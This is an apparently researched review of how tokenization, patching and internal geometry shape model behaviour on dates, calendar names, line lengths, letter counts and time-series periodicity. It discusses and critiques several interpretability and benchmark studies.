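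The ideal division of 20250312 is 2025|03|12. The division 202|503|12 also has three tokens but shares only "12" with it, so the cosine similarity is 1/3 and θ is 2/3. This gives F = 0.10 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.30. Llama 3 splits 27 October 1606, written as 10271606, into 102|716|06. None of these tokens appears in the ideal division, 10|27|1606, so θ is 1 and F is 0.40.

For 10271606 split into single digits, the formula gives 0.65, but the paper reports 0.55. With either value, the single-digit split counts as more fragmented than 102|716|06, even though only the latter has tokens that combine digits from the month and day or from the day and year. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate the ratio rigorously.

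### Accuracy on common and uncommon dates

The DateAugBench benchmark has 6,500 questions, made by taking 1,050 original questions and rewriting their dates in several formats. Three thousand ask about a fact in a passage, such as which team a footballer played for on a given date. Another 1,500 ask whether two strings refer to the same date, and 2,000 ask for calculations, such as the date 10,000 days before 5/4/2025. That question has two accepted answers, because 5/4 can mean 5 April or 4 May.

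Even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, got 89 per cent of the same-date questions right. The other two tasks were much harder. GPT-4o mini scored 53 per cent on the passages and 57 per cent on the calculations.

The paper links heavy fragmentation to losses of up to 10 percentage points on historical and future dates. Some of the drops in its results are larger:

| Model | Before 2000 | 2000–2009 | 2010–2025 | After 2025 |
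|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 61.7 | 67.9 | 70.5 | 58.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 49.5 | 62.4 | 73.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51.4 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.3 | 48.8 | 50.5 | 42.8 |

Across six models and the four periods, fragmentation and accuracy had a correlation of −0.61. But the results for Llama and Qwen make it doubtful that fragmentation is the main cause of lower accuracy. Llama 3's fragmentation ratio stays between 0.27 and 0.30 in all four periods, because its tokenizer splits 1799 and 2019 in the same place. Its accuracy still fell by 5 points on the oldest dates and 8 points on future ones. Qwen's average ratio is almost twice Llama's (0.55 compared with 0.29), yet Qwen was more accurate in every period.

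Scores also varied with the date format. Llama 3 scored 50.9 per cent on dates such as 12/03/2025 and 34.6 per cent on dates such as 20250312. Slashes keep tokens from crossing the boundaries between day, month and year, but they also show where those boundaries are, which would help under any tokenizer. Results from models with single-digit tokens could separate these two effects. However, 12 of the paper's 18 figures for such models (Qwen, Gemma and Phi) match results for different models in its table by period to two decimal places, so they may be copying errors.

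### Where a model puts the date back together

To find where models reassemble a date, Bhatia and colleagues gave four Qwen 2.5 models pairs of dates in different formats, such as 20250312 and 12/03/2025. In half the pairs, both dates referred to the same day. At each layer, they trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the question's last token to predict whether the dates matched. They define the tokenization compensation point as the first layer where the probe reaches 80 per cent accuracy.

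| Model | Layers | 1600–2010 | 2010–2025 | 2025–2599 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 24 | 12 | never | 12 |
| 1.5B | 28 | 15 | 16 | 15 |
| 3B | 36 | 8 | 21 | 8 |
| 7B | 28 | 4 | 17 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that larger models repair fragmented dates in earlier layers. This holds for the two wide date ranges, except in the 1.5B model. It does not hold for 2010–2025, where the three larger models all needed 57 to 61 per cent of their layers to do so.

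Surprisingly, the most familiar dates, those from 2010–2025, took longest. A likely reason is that the wider ranges made the task easier. If the researchers drew the two dates in each mismatched pair independently, about three quarters of the mismatched pairs from 1600–2010 differ in the first two digits of the year. A probe that compared only those digits would be right 88 per cent of the time for that range, well above the threshold, and 92 per cent of the time for 2025–2599. It would do no better than chance for 2010–2025, because every year in that range starts with 20. The paper's explanation is that tokenizers split the prefix "20" unevenly, but this seems less likely because Qwen 2.5 has one token per digit and splits every year in the same way.

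The early layers in the table may therefore show where a model can tell two centuries apart. The figures for 2010–2025 are better evidence of reassembly, and they indicate that it happens a little past the middle of the network.

Bhatia and colleagues also looked for the order in which Llama 3 combines the pieces of a date. They measured how strongly each hidden state predicted each piece as the next token, and how much that piece's probability fell when they replaced an input token with an unrelated one. They then scored the possible orders. For "Is 03122025 a valid date?", where the date is split into 031|220|25, the highest-scoring order was 25, 220, 031 and then the answer "yes". Across 100 dates in six formats, the order varied with the format and usually did not run from year to month to day.

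This evidence is weaker than the probe results. The score uses hand-chosen weights, including a bonus for left-to-right order, and the researchers did not validate it. In the example, all the pieces also became active at layers 26 and 27, so it is weak evidence of a sequence. A causal intervention would be more convincing, such as replacing the hidden state for "031" with one from an impossible date, such as 99122025, at one layer after another. The layer where the replacement stops changing the answer would show when the model has finished using that piece.

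### Dates in five languages

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues extended the work to German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (March 2026). They translated 750 English questions and wrote the dates in four formats per language, including the Islamic and Chinese lunar calendars, which gave 15,000 questions. They also reset the ratio's weights to match people's ratings of how badly 100 dates had been broken up.

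The table gives the correlation between fragmentation and accuracy in three of the languages.

| Task | Hausa | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date arithmetic | −0.97 | −0.89 | −0.17 |
| Time-zone conversion | −0.74 | −0.54 | −0.15 |
| Order of events | −0.58 | −0.29 | 0.06 |

A regression on 285,000 answers from 19 models gave a similar result. Fragmentation predicted errors in Hausa and Arabic (coefficient −0.126) but had almost no effect in English, German and Chinese (0.009). In those three languages, a linear probe's success at reading calendar values from the hidden states predicted accuracy better than fragmentation did.

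The researchers suggest that models see enough fragmented dates in English to learn how to combine the fragments. The web collection they used as a guide has about 300 gigabytes of English text and 0.3 gigabytes of Hausa. They describe their results as correlational, and two languages are a small sample of the languages with little training data.

Every model listed was less accurate in Hausa than in English, even though all 14 tokenizers compared fragmented Gregorian dates less in Hausa, so fragmentation does not explain the gap. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 41.3 per cent in Hausa and 66.7 per cent in English, although Llama 3's fragmentation ratios were 0.12 in Hausa and 0.34 in English. Some scores also suggest problems unrelated to dates. GPT-4o did much better in Arabic than in English, and Qwen 3 14B did far worse than the 4B version.

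Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, and the multilingual one asked for answers without written working.

### Separating the cut from rarity

Rarity in the training data could explain much of both studies' results. BPE tends to split rare words into more tokens, and the model also has fewer examples to learn them from. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps the English "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into O|kt|oba. If a model handles "Oktoba" badly, the cause may be the split, too little Hausa in the training data, or both. Rarity also fits Llama's losses on old and future dates, which occurred with almost no change in fragmentation.

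The way a text is split into tokens can still affect a model's accuracy. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by changing the tokens that represent a text without changing its characters. Grouping digits from the right raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5 to 70.2 per cent. When ordinary English was split at random, the same model still kept 88 per cent of its usual performance across 20 benchmarks.

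Models are less robust to changes in tokenization in other languages. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, tested random splits in 27 languages. Average scores fell by 24 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, 11 per cent in Qwen3 8B and 10 per cent in Gemma 3 12B. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into more pieces. A bad split can therefore do more harm in a language such as Hausa, even if rarity explains the model's initial weakness there. Neither experiment focused on dates, though, and the new splits were also unfamiliar to the models.

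A controlled test would vary the cut and the rarity of the date separately. One version could give a model the same string in two unfamiliar divisions with equal numbers of tokens:

| Date | Respects the borders | Crosses the borders |
|---|---|---|
| 20250312 | 20, 25, 03, 12 | 202, 50, 31, 2 |
| 17250312 | 17, 25, 03, 12 | 172, 50, 31, 2 |

If crossing borders causes errors, accuracy should be higher in the middle column for both rows. If rarity causes them, accuracy should be lower in the second row for both columns. The questions should require only calendar arithmetic, such as adding 30 days, because a question about 1725 may also depend on a little-known fact. Counting how often a date appears in the training text would measure its rarity better than using its age.

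Like the comma experiments, this test would not show what a model would have learned with another tokenizer. Lesci and colleagues' comparison of strings on either side of the vocabulary cutoff could help with years, but few years are likely to fall near the cutoff. Training matched models would therefore give a clearer answer.

### Weekdays and months on a circle

Names of weekdays and months express calendar time without digits and are usually single tokens, so they allow a different comparison. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found both sets of names arranged in calendar order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped similar entries in the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders and looked for groups that needed at least two dimensions, meaning no rotation could separate such a group into independent parts.

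A circle suits weekdays, as it does hours of the day, because Sunday is one day from Monday. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced circle are 51.4° apart, and Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, measured angles of 44° to 60° in Llama 3.1 8B. Every Monday can share one position because it is the same day of the week, whereas a number circle with period 10 puts different values, such as 3 and 13, in the same place.

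Gupta and colleagues also confirmed that all seven weekday names are single tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, so neither splitting nor decimal notation can have produced the weekday circle. Karkada and colleagues showed that patterns in ordinary text are enough to produce a circle for the months. A circle in the representation of digit strings is therefore not by itself evidence that the tokenizer influenced it.

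A circular plot does not prove that a quantity is cyclic. Engels and colleagues found the years of the twentieth century on a circle in GPT-2, although 1999 does not lead back to 1900. Karkada and colleagues show that an open timeline can trace looping curves when plotted along two of its main directions, so its ends can look closer together than they are.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 month questions correctly but only 29 of 49 weekday questions, so calendar arithmetic can fail even when every name is a single token. They then moved the hidden state for the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replaced everything else in the state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole state.

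The circle therefore identifies the starting day or month, but the model need not calculate by moving around it. Feucht and colleagues found that, to find the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The addition happens at layer 18, and a circle for the answer appears at layers 22 to 25. For offsets of up to one full cycle, most errors came when the answer wrapped around to the start. Even when the model gave the wrong month, its internal sum was often right. For "twenty months after October", the sum is 30, and the hard step is converting 30 to June.

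The weekday circle also doesn't seem to work as a continuous clock. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts Mistral's representation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifts it towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama, but clock times moved the state by at most 6.3°, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

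When researchers moved the model's internal state steadily around the circle of weekdays in an early layer, the model's output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. They conclude that the circle consists of seven separate states. This may be specific to concepts with a few distinct names, and they have not tested continuous ones such as colour.

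## Character position and line length

A model's input contains the pieces of a number or a date, but not the character count of a line of text. The model even has to learn from data how long each token is, such as three characters for "the" and nine for "engineers".

Models need character lengths to continue text with a fixed line width, as in source code, old emails and court rulings. Such text breaks a line when the next word would not fit, so predicting the break requires the number of characters already on the line, the line width and the length of the next word. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

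### From token lengths to a line break

In the paper's main example, the lines hold about 50 characters, and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters. The model has to infer the line width from the earlier lines because the prompt doesn't include it.

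The count starts with the embeddings, which carry information about each token's length. Attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention within a layer, then combine these lengths. A simplified head shows how. Suppose it divides its attention between the last newline (the token that ends a line) and the j tokens since then. Each of those tokens gets a share α and contributes its length ℓ, while the newline gets the rest and contributes nothing. The output is

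α · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_j),

which is proportional to the number of characters in the line. With α = 1/20, this works for up to 20 tokens.

The real heads are cruder and work together. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends only to the newline, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Once it stops attending to the newline, its output indicates about 40 characters, as if the line held eight tokens of five characters each. This estimate is lower if the recent tokens are short and higher if they are long. Other heads do the same at different distances from the newline. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

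The model stores the line width at the newline tokens, in a form similar to the character count. It compares the two using attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads. An attention head scores an earlier token by taking the dot product of a vector computed from the current token and one computed from the earlier token. A boundary head rotates these vectors so that each count lines up best with a slightly larger width. As the line fills up, the head attends more strongly to the newline, which indicates that the limit is near.

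The output of a single boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left in the line. For example, one head gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left. The model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets, and the sum distinguishes all the distances that matter.

In later layers, the model combines the space left with the length of the word it predicts next. In the example, 8 characters remain, and "aluminum" needs 9 with its space. The model represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear threshold can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a threshold ranked a true line break above a position without one 91 per cent of the time. Some errors arise because the model predicted a different word. The study does not explain how the model handles words of several tokens.

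### A high R² without a line

A linear probe on Haiku's hidden states after an early layer predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the model does not represent the count along a straight line. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six directions to capture 95 per cent of their variance.

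The probe succeeds by finding one direction in which the count rises and ignoring the others, much as height alone shows how far someone has climbed a spiral staircase. Its accuracy is less impressive than it seems. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 means a typical error of about five characters, but the choice between "aluminum" and a new line depends on a single character.

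Gurnee and colleagues had first tried to find the mechanism with probes and interventions alone, and made little progress. A probe tests only for a quantity chosen in advance, and they trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They also did not expect the model to represent line width only at newlines.

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), the technology company T-Tech repeated part of the study on open models. It reported both probe results and accuracy at predicting line breaks, and the two often did not match.

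| Model | Best R² at any layer | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.87 | 78% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.85 | 63% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.74 | 36% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.72 | 64% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.49 | 64–75% (range for Gemma 3 models) |
| GPT-2 | 0.36 | 12–20% (range for GPT-2 models) |

The two Pythia models have almost the same R², but the larger one predicts far more line breaks. Even the weakest Gemma 3 model predicts line breaks much better than Pythia 160M, although Gemma 3 4B has a much lower R² than Pythia 160M. R², which measures how well a straight line fits the hidden states, is therefore a poor guide to how well a model uses the count.

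T-Tech also wrapped all its text at 150 characters. With a single width, the number of characters used determines the number left, so these probes cannot show which of the two a model represents. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by using widths from 15 to 150.

### Why a curve works better than one dimension or 150

A model that used a single dimension to represent character counts would have to place 150 counts along a ray, far enough apart that noise wouldn't blur adjacent counts together. The largest counts would then need very long vectors. Transformers also rescale their hidden states to a standard length before each step of computation, which would erase much of the difference between points on the same ray.

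Comparing the count with the width would also be difficult. Attention relies on dot products, and in one dimension a dot product is ordinary multiplication. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100, while 42 and 100 give 4,200, so the score keeps growing when it should peak near a match. For points on a circle at angles θᵢ and θₖ, the dot product is

cos θᵢ cos θₖ + sin θᵢ sin θₖ = cos(θᵢ − θₖ).

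The dot product of two points on a circle is highest when their angles are equal. Rotating one of the points moves this peak, so a boundary head can respond when the character count is a few characters below the line width.

At the other extreme, the model could give each count its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. That would use 150 dimensions, and 42 would be as far from 43 as from 120, so a small error in the estimate could do as much harm as a large one.

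A curve in a few dimensions is a compromise, and an invented example shows what more dimensions add. In one version, the character count goes once around a circle over 150 characters, which takes two dimensions. In the other, it goes around three circles once, twice and three times over the same range, which takes six. The table gives the similarity between two counts in each version, where 1 means identical.

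| Difference in characters | One circle | Three circles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.67 | −0.08 |
| 40 | −0.10 | −0.26 |
| 55 | −0.67 | 0.01 |
| 75 | −1.00 | −0.33 |

With three circles, similarity falls much faster as the difference between two counts grows, so nearby counts are easier to tell apart, but it rises again at a difference of around 55. Haiku's representation of the count has similar ripples, and waves of this kind describe its curve almost as well as the best possible set of directions.

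The ripples can arise even when the quantity being represented does not repeat. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours in the sequence and repelled all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. Fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions can therefore produce periodic structure, even without decimal notation or a tokenizer.

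In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, T-Tech found that the curve for the character count makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the width of the test lines. The models may not represent the count with a true 155-character period, because an open curve can look like a loop when plotted, as the curve for the years of the twentieth century does. Repeating the test with 80-character lines would show whether the apparent period comes from the model or from the range of counts tested.

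### Changing and misleading the count

Interventions show that Haiku uses the curve. Gurnee and colleagues took the hidden state h at the end of the "aluminum" prompt and replaced the average state for 42 characters, μ₄₂, with the average for another count c:

h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

The researchers substituted a different character count in three early layers and made a matching change at the previous token. The probability of a line break changed with the substituted count, even when they changed only the six dimensions that contain the curve. In a separate test, deleting these dimensions greatly worsened predictions when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise.

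The researchers also found that the string "@@" can disrupt the count. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous newline also attend to "@@", which file-comparison tools use to mark the start of a changed passage. In the output of these tools, it makes sense to start counting somewhere other than the newline. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line lengths disrupted the prediction of a line break.

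Of 180 two-character sequences inserted, only a few greatly reduced the probability of a newline from its original 79 per cent, and most of those were code symbols or separators. The effect tended to be larger when the inserted characters drew more attention away from the newline. Haiku's count is therefore a learned estimate that depends on cues about where a line starts, and a misplaced cue can make it inaccurate.

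### Ten features as a second cut

The tokenizer splits text into discrete units, and a researcher's tools can also split the model's internal representation into discrete features. Gurnee and colleagues examined Haiku with a relative of the sparse autoencoder that had a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features tracked the character count. Each was active over part of the range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and overlapped with the next. The ranges were wider at higher counts.

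Two or three of the ten features are active at a time, and their relative strengths indicate positions in between. Together the ten reproduce the curve well, apart from slight kinks near each feature. In the model, the count varies continuously along the curve rather than falling into ten categories. The tool divides the curve into overlapping pieces because it can use only a few features at once.

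Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with very similar ranges, which suggests that the boundaries between features follow the shape of the curve. Some features also split in another way. Three covered roughly the same stretch of the line, but one was active at all line widths, one mainly in wide text and one mainly near the line's end.

Other dictionaries may divide curves less neatly. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways to capture a curve. A compact group of features can span the space that contains it, or each feature can cover one region of the curve. They found that sparse autoencoders mix the two in a fragmented way, a pattern they call dilution.

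Such fragmentation can make a description in terms of features needlessly complicated even when it is true, which Gurnee and colleagues call a *complexity tax*. For example, comparing the count with the width involves many interactions between count features and width features, while the geometric description involves only one curve rotating to line up with another. The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. Finding the simpler description took a lot of work, even for a quantity that is easy to measure, and would be harder for a concept with no obvious scale.

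T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of position features often sounded plausible but missed the features' role. Someone who read only the descriptions might think the features were unrelated, when together they represent a single continuous quantity.

### Counting letters in a word

Tokens also hide the letters in a word, and models have been much worse at identifying them. The best-known test is to count the r's in "strawberry". In December 2025, Dataconomy (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT still answered two, while Claude, Gemini and Grok correctly answered three. ChatGPT's official account announced in April 2026 that it could now pass the test, but TechRadar (2026) reported that users then found it failed on "cranberry".

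A correct answer to such a famous question is weak evidence of general ability, because developers can train for it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) presents evidence that some developers had done so. It also gives examples from November 2025 of leading models failing on misspelled and invented words. In a later comparison by the AI vendor Opper, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all answered "three". Claude also spelled out the word, which helps because it gives each letter its own token.

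Larger tests show that models are worse at locating letters than at counting them. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven older models, including GPT-4o, on words and other strings of 4 to 10 characters. On average, the models counted a given letter correctly 77 per cent of the time, but found the position of its first occurrence only 44 per cent of the time and its last occurrence 32 per cent. Counting errors had almost no correlation with the number of tokens in a word. Position errors were more common when the letter was inside a long token, so tokenization seems to obscure where letters are more than how many there are.

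The 77 per cent may overstate the models' counting ability, because a letter found in a short word usually appears only once, so answering 1 is usually right. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used equal numbers of questions with the answers 1, 2 and 3. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters scored close to the 33 per cent expected by chance, although probes could usually read the count from the models' hidden states. Most of the Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered 1. The researchers found no attention heads that specialized in carrying letter information to the answer, whereas Haiku has counting and boundary heads.

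More recent open models do better, but not on every task. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on counting the characters in a word. Without written reasoning, accuracy was 98 per cent for words of one token and 46 per cent for words of six or more. With reasoning, it was 100 and 75 per cent. Larni and colleagues attribute the decline to tokenization, but words with more tokens also tend to be longer and rarer. When the task was to extract the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, even the best model succeeded only 6.75 per cent of the time.

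### Common and rare tasks

The fact that tokens hide individual characters cannot explain why models are good at predicting line breaks but bad at counting letters. With the same tokenizer, Gemma 2 9B predicted 78 per cent of line breaks in T-Tech's test but did little better than chance on Datta and colleagues' letter counts.

Models are most likely better at estimating line length than at counting letters because they get more practice at it in training. Text with a fixed line width is common on the web, and every line gives a model feedback on its estimate of the length. People rarely write down how many times a letter appears in a word, so ordinary text provides little training in counting letters. T-Tech's results also suggest that training data matters. Pythia 410M predicted 64 per cent of line breaks, while GPT-2 XL, which is several times larger, predicted 20 per cent. The two models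 also differ in tokenizer and architecture, so a firmer test would train matched models with and without fixed-width text.

The tasks also require different levels of precision. Most words either fit easily on the line or are clearly too long, so a model can place many line breaks correctly even if its count is off by a few characters. Counting letters requires an exact count, and extracting text by position requires an exact count over thousands of characters.

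Models that read bytes, roughly one per letter in English, avoid the problem of hidden letters. LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a method for converting existing models to read bytes with less than 1 per cent of the usual training. Such a model would still have to count characters, and counting can be hard even when every item is visible. In a test from Dai and Fan's *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), Claude Fable 5 lost count of identical, separated items after 317.

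## Patches in time series and images

A language model has to learn to count characters because its tokens vary in length. Patches all have the same length, so it is easy to work out where each one starts. However, depending on the patch length, a repeating pattern in the data can line up with the patches or shift position from one patch to the next.

### Three periods and one patch length

Suppose a model cuts a series into patches of 16 steps with no overlap, so each patch starts 16 steps after the previous one. If the series contains a wave with a period of p steps, the wave's phase (the fraction of its cycle completed so far) advances by 16/p of a cycle from the start of one patch to the start of the next.

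| Period | Starting phases of the first four patches | Patches repeat after |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 patch (16 steps) |
| 24 | 0, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3 patches (48 steps) |
| 17 | 0, 16/17, 15/17, 14/17 | 17 patches (272 steps) |

With a period of 16, every patch holds the same readings and gets the same vector, so the model can tell the patches apart only by using information about their position. With a period of 24, as in hourly data with a daily cycle, three different patches repeat in sequence.

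If a series has a period of 17 steps and each patch covers 16, each patch stops one step short of a full cycle, so the starting phase moves back by 1/17 of a cycle per patch. It returns to its original value after 17 patches, or 272 steps. The first readings of the patches, taken alone, would show a slow wave with a period of 272 steps, 16 times the true period.

The other readings reveal the fast wave. For the series sin(2πt/17), the first patch starts at 0, climbs to 1.00 by its fifth reading and falls to −1.00 by its fourteenth. Three neighbouring readings are even enough to calculate the period, because any sine wave with period p satisfies

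x_(t−1) + x_(t+1) = 2 cos(2π/p) · x_t.

The first three readings are 0, 0.3612 and 0.6737. Dividing the sum of the outer two by the middle one gives 1.865, which corresponds to a period of 17. A period of 272 would give 1.999. The alignment between the patches and the wave repeats every 272 steps, but the readings within each patch still follow the 17-step wave.

### Leakage, resolution and aliasing

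*Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (Tian, Jin and colleagues, 2026) analyses two ways of dividing a time series into tokens. A patch takes consecutive readings, such as 1 to 16. A "phase token" takes readings at regular intervals, such as 1, 17, 33 and so on, and the next one takes 2, 18, 34. The two methods distort frequencies in different ways.

Aliasing occurs when readings are too far apart to follow a fast wave, which then looks like a slower one. A token that keeps every S-th reading represents a wave correctly only if the wave's period is longer than 2S steps. When S is 16, all three periods in the table are too short. Within a single phase token, the wave of period 16 looks constant, and the waves of period 24 and 17 appear to have periods of 48 and 272.

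Spectral leakage comes from cutting a short patch out of a longer wave. The discrete Fourier transform describes the patch using only waves that fit into it a whole number of times. A sine wave of period 16 fits a 16-step patch exactly, so it has strength 8 at one cycle per patch and zero at the other frequencies. A sine wave of period 24 completes only two thirds of a cycle in each patch. In its first patch, the strengths at zero, one, two and three cycles are about 6.1, 5.7, 1.2 and 0.7. The patch seems to contain a large constant and several waves, although the series is a single wave.

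The general pattern of leakage for a patch of length L is

|sin(ωL/2) / sin(ω/2)|,

where ω is the distance from the true frequency in radians per step. This curve has a tall central peak and smaller ones on both sides, the highest of which is a little over a fifth as tall. A strong wave can therefore hide a weak one at a nearby frequency.

Shorter patches have lower frequency resolution because the central peak in their spectrum is wider. In a patch of L steps, two waves form separate peaks only if their frequencies differ by at least 1/L cycles per step, which is 1/16 for a 16-step patch. Periods of 16 and 17 steps differ in frequency by only 1/272, so separating them takes a patch of at least 272 steps. This limit applies when the spectrum contains both waves. The three-reading formula avoids it because it applies only to a single clean wave.

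### One token and the whole series

Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, attribute aliasing to patching, whereas Tian and colleagues attribute aliasing to phase tokens, and leakage and limited resolution to patches. These accounts differ because Tian and colleagues analyse the readings inside one token, while Yu and colleagues analyse comparisons between patches, which can start only every 16 steps.

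To measure this effect, Yu and colleagues took the last 64 readings of each of more than 10,000 series and searched the same series for the most similar earlier stretch that started at a patch boundary. The best matches generally got worse as patches got longer. If a series repeats every 17 steps, for example, moving back one 16-step patch leaves the two stretches 1/17 of a cycle out of phase, with a correlation of about 0.93. An exact match requires moving back 17 patches.

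Aliasing can affect how patches align even though every patch keeps all its readings. The matching test used raw data, so it shows that patch boundaries make repetition harder to find, but not that a trained model misses it.

Tian and colleagues make a stronger claim, that tokenization permanently discards information before attention can use it. This is true of a single token, which does not contain the rest of the series. But the patches together contain every reading, as do the 16 phase tokens, and a wide enough linear embedding is reversible. Tian and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that models process tokens independently and that methods for sharing information between them have limited capacity. However, the attention layers in a patch-based transformer exist to combine patches, so limited capacity would make the information harder to use but would not remove it.

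Their reconstruction test has the same weakness. It rebuilds the whole series from a single patch by filling the remaining positions with zeros, so most of the error comes from readings that were never in that patch. TimeFT, the researchers' own tokenizer, splits the series' spectrum into bands, shifts each band down to low frequencies and samples it at regular intervals. On many datasets, its reconstruction error is more than 80 per cent lower than the single patch's.

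TimeFT's tokens are also much larger. For a series of 320 readings and a sampling interval of 16, the published formulas give 340 numbers per token, compared with 16 in a patch. With more numbers than the series has readings, a token can unsurprisingly reproduce the whole series. Adding TimeFT to PatchTST, a patch-based transformer, reduced the mean squared error of 96-step forecasts by 2.0 to 10.5 per cent on seven datasets. The gain could come from less distortion, or from including information about the whole series in every token.

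### Patch lengths of 1 and 16

Yu and colleagues tested how patch length affects Chronos-Bolt, an Amazon forecasting model that normally uses patches of 16 time steps. They pretrained another version with patches of one time step and gave both models the series sin(8t) + sin(117t). The model with 16-step patches continued the slow wave but largely missed the fast one, which the version with one-step patches captured better.

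They also proved a theorem about how a small neural network embeds patches. It has two parts:

- If all the patches contain frequencies from one narrow band, their embeddings occupy few dimensions. The number is at most proportional to the width of the band.
- If each patch comes from a different band, a network with random weights spreads the embeddings over many dimensions. The number grows in proportion to the number of patches.

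The first part holds if the weights do not shrink these particular patches unusually strongly and the constant term does not dominate. The second part needs a constant term that centres the network's internal values. In a simulation with 64-step patches, embeddings from separate bands spread out almost evenly over the available dimensions.

The theorem explains how a model can keep fast and slow patterns apart, but not why the model neglects fast ones, since the theorem treats all frequencies alike. Yu and colleagues attribute this neglect to training, where attention learns to respond to slow patterns because they dominate many real series. In Chronos-Bolt's first layer, attention scores were much larger for sin(8t) than for sin(117t), and scores for the combined series mostly followed the slow wave.

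The 16-step model forecast the fast wave much better when the researchers replaced sin(117t) with sin(128t), even though the new wave is faster. They attribute this to attention matching patches by the slow wave. Since 128 is a multiple of 8, the fast wave looks the same each time the slow one repeats, so patches that match on the slow wave also match on the fast one.

The patch grid may also have contributed. If t covers one full turn in 512 steps, the input length in another of the paper's experiments, sin(128t) has a period of exactly four steps, so every patch contains the same four cycles. The period of sin(117t) would be about 4.4 steps, so its phase would shift from patch to patch. Testing a wave whose frequency is a multiple of 8 but that doesn't complete a whole number of cycles in each patch would separate the two explanations.

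Longer patches also have advantages. Random noise added to a sine wave affected the 16-step model less. This model also did better on series that switched between fast and slow sections, because the fast sections had less effect on its forecast of the slow ones.

Models can lose periodic structure for reasons other than patching. Chronos-Bolt adds a special token to the end of its input to collect information about the whole series. In a version of the model, large values from this token leaked into earlier positions and disrupted the representation of a sine wave. Patching cannot have caused this, because each patch in that version held only one reading. The disruption was greatest in the coordinates where the token had large values, and blocking other positions from attending to the token preserved the wave much better.

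### Binned values in Chronos

The original Chronos model puts each reading in a bin and gives every bin its own learned vector, which starts out random. With the 20-unit bins described earlier, 479 and 481 fall in different bins, so before training their vectors are no more closely related than those for 479 and 900.

Training only partly restores the order of the values. Yu and colleagues compared Chronos with the single-reading version of Chronos-Bolt, which computes each vector from the exact value. The vectors for nearby values were further apart in angle in Chronos, and the difference grew with the number of bins. Binning therefore exaggerates the differences between values in neighbouring bins, while values in the same bin become indistinguishable.

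This separation appears to affect how Chronos uses earlier data. Chronos concentrates its attention on the few positions that best match the current one, while Chronos-Bolt spreads its attention more evenly. Chronos tends to find an earlier stretch that resembles the latest readings and copy what came next, which Yu and colleagues call "parroting". Chronos continued a regular sine wave almost perfectly.

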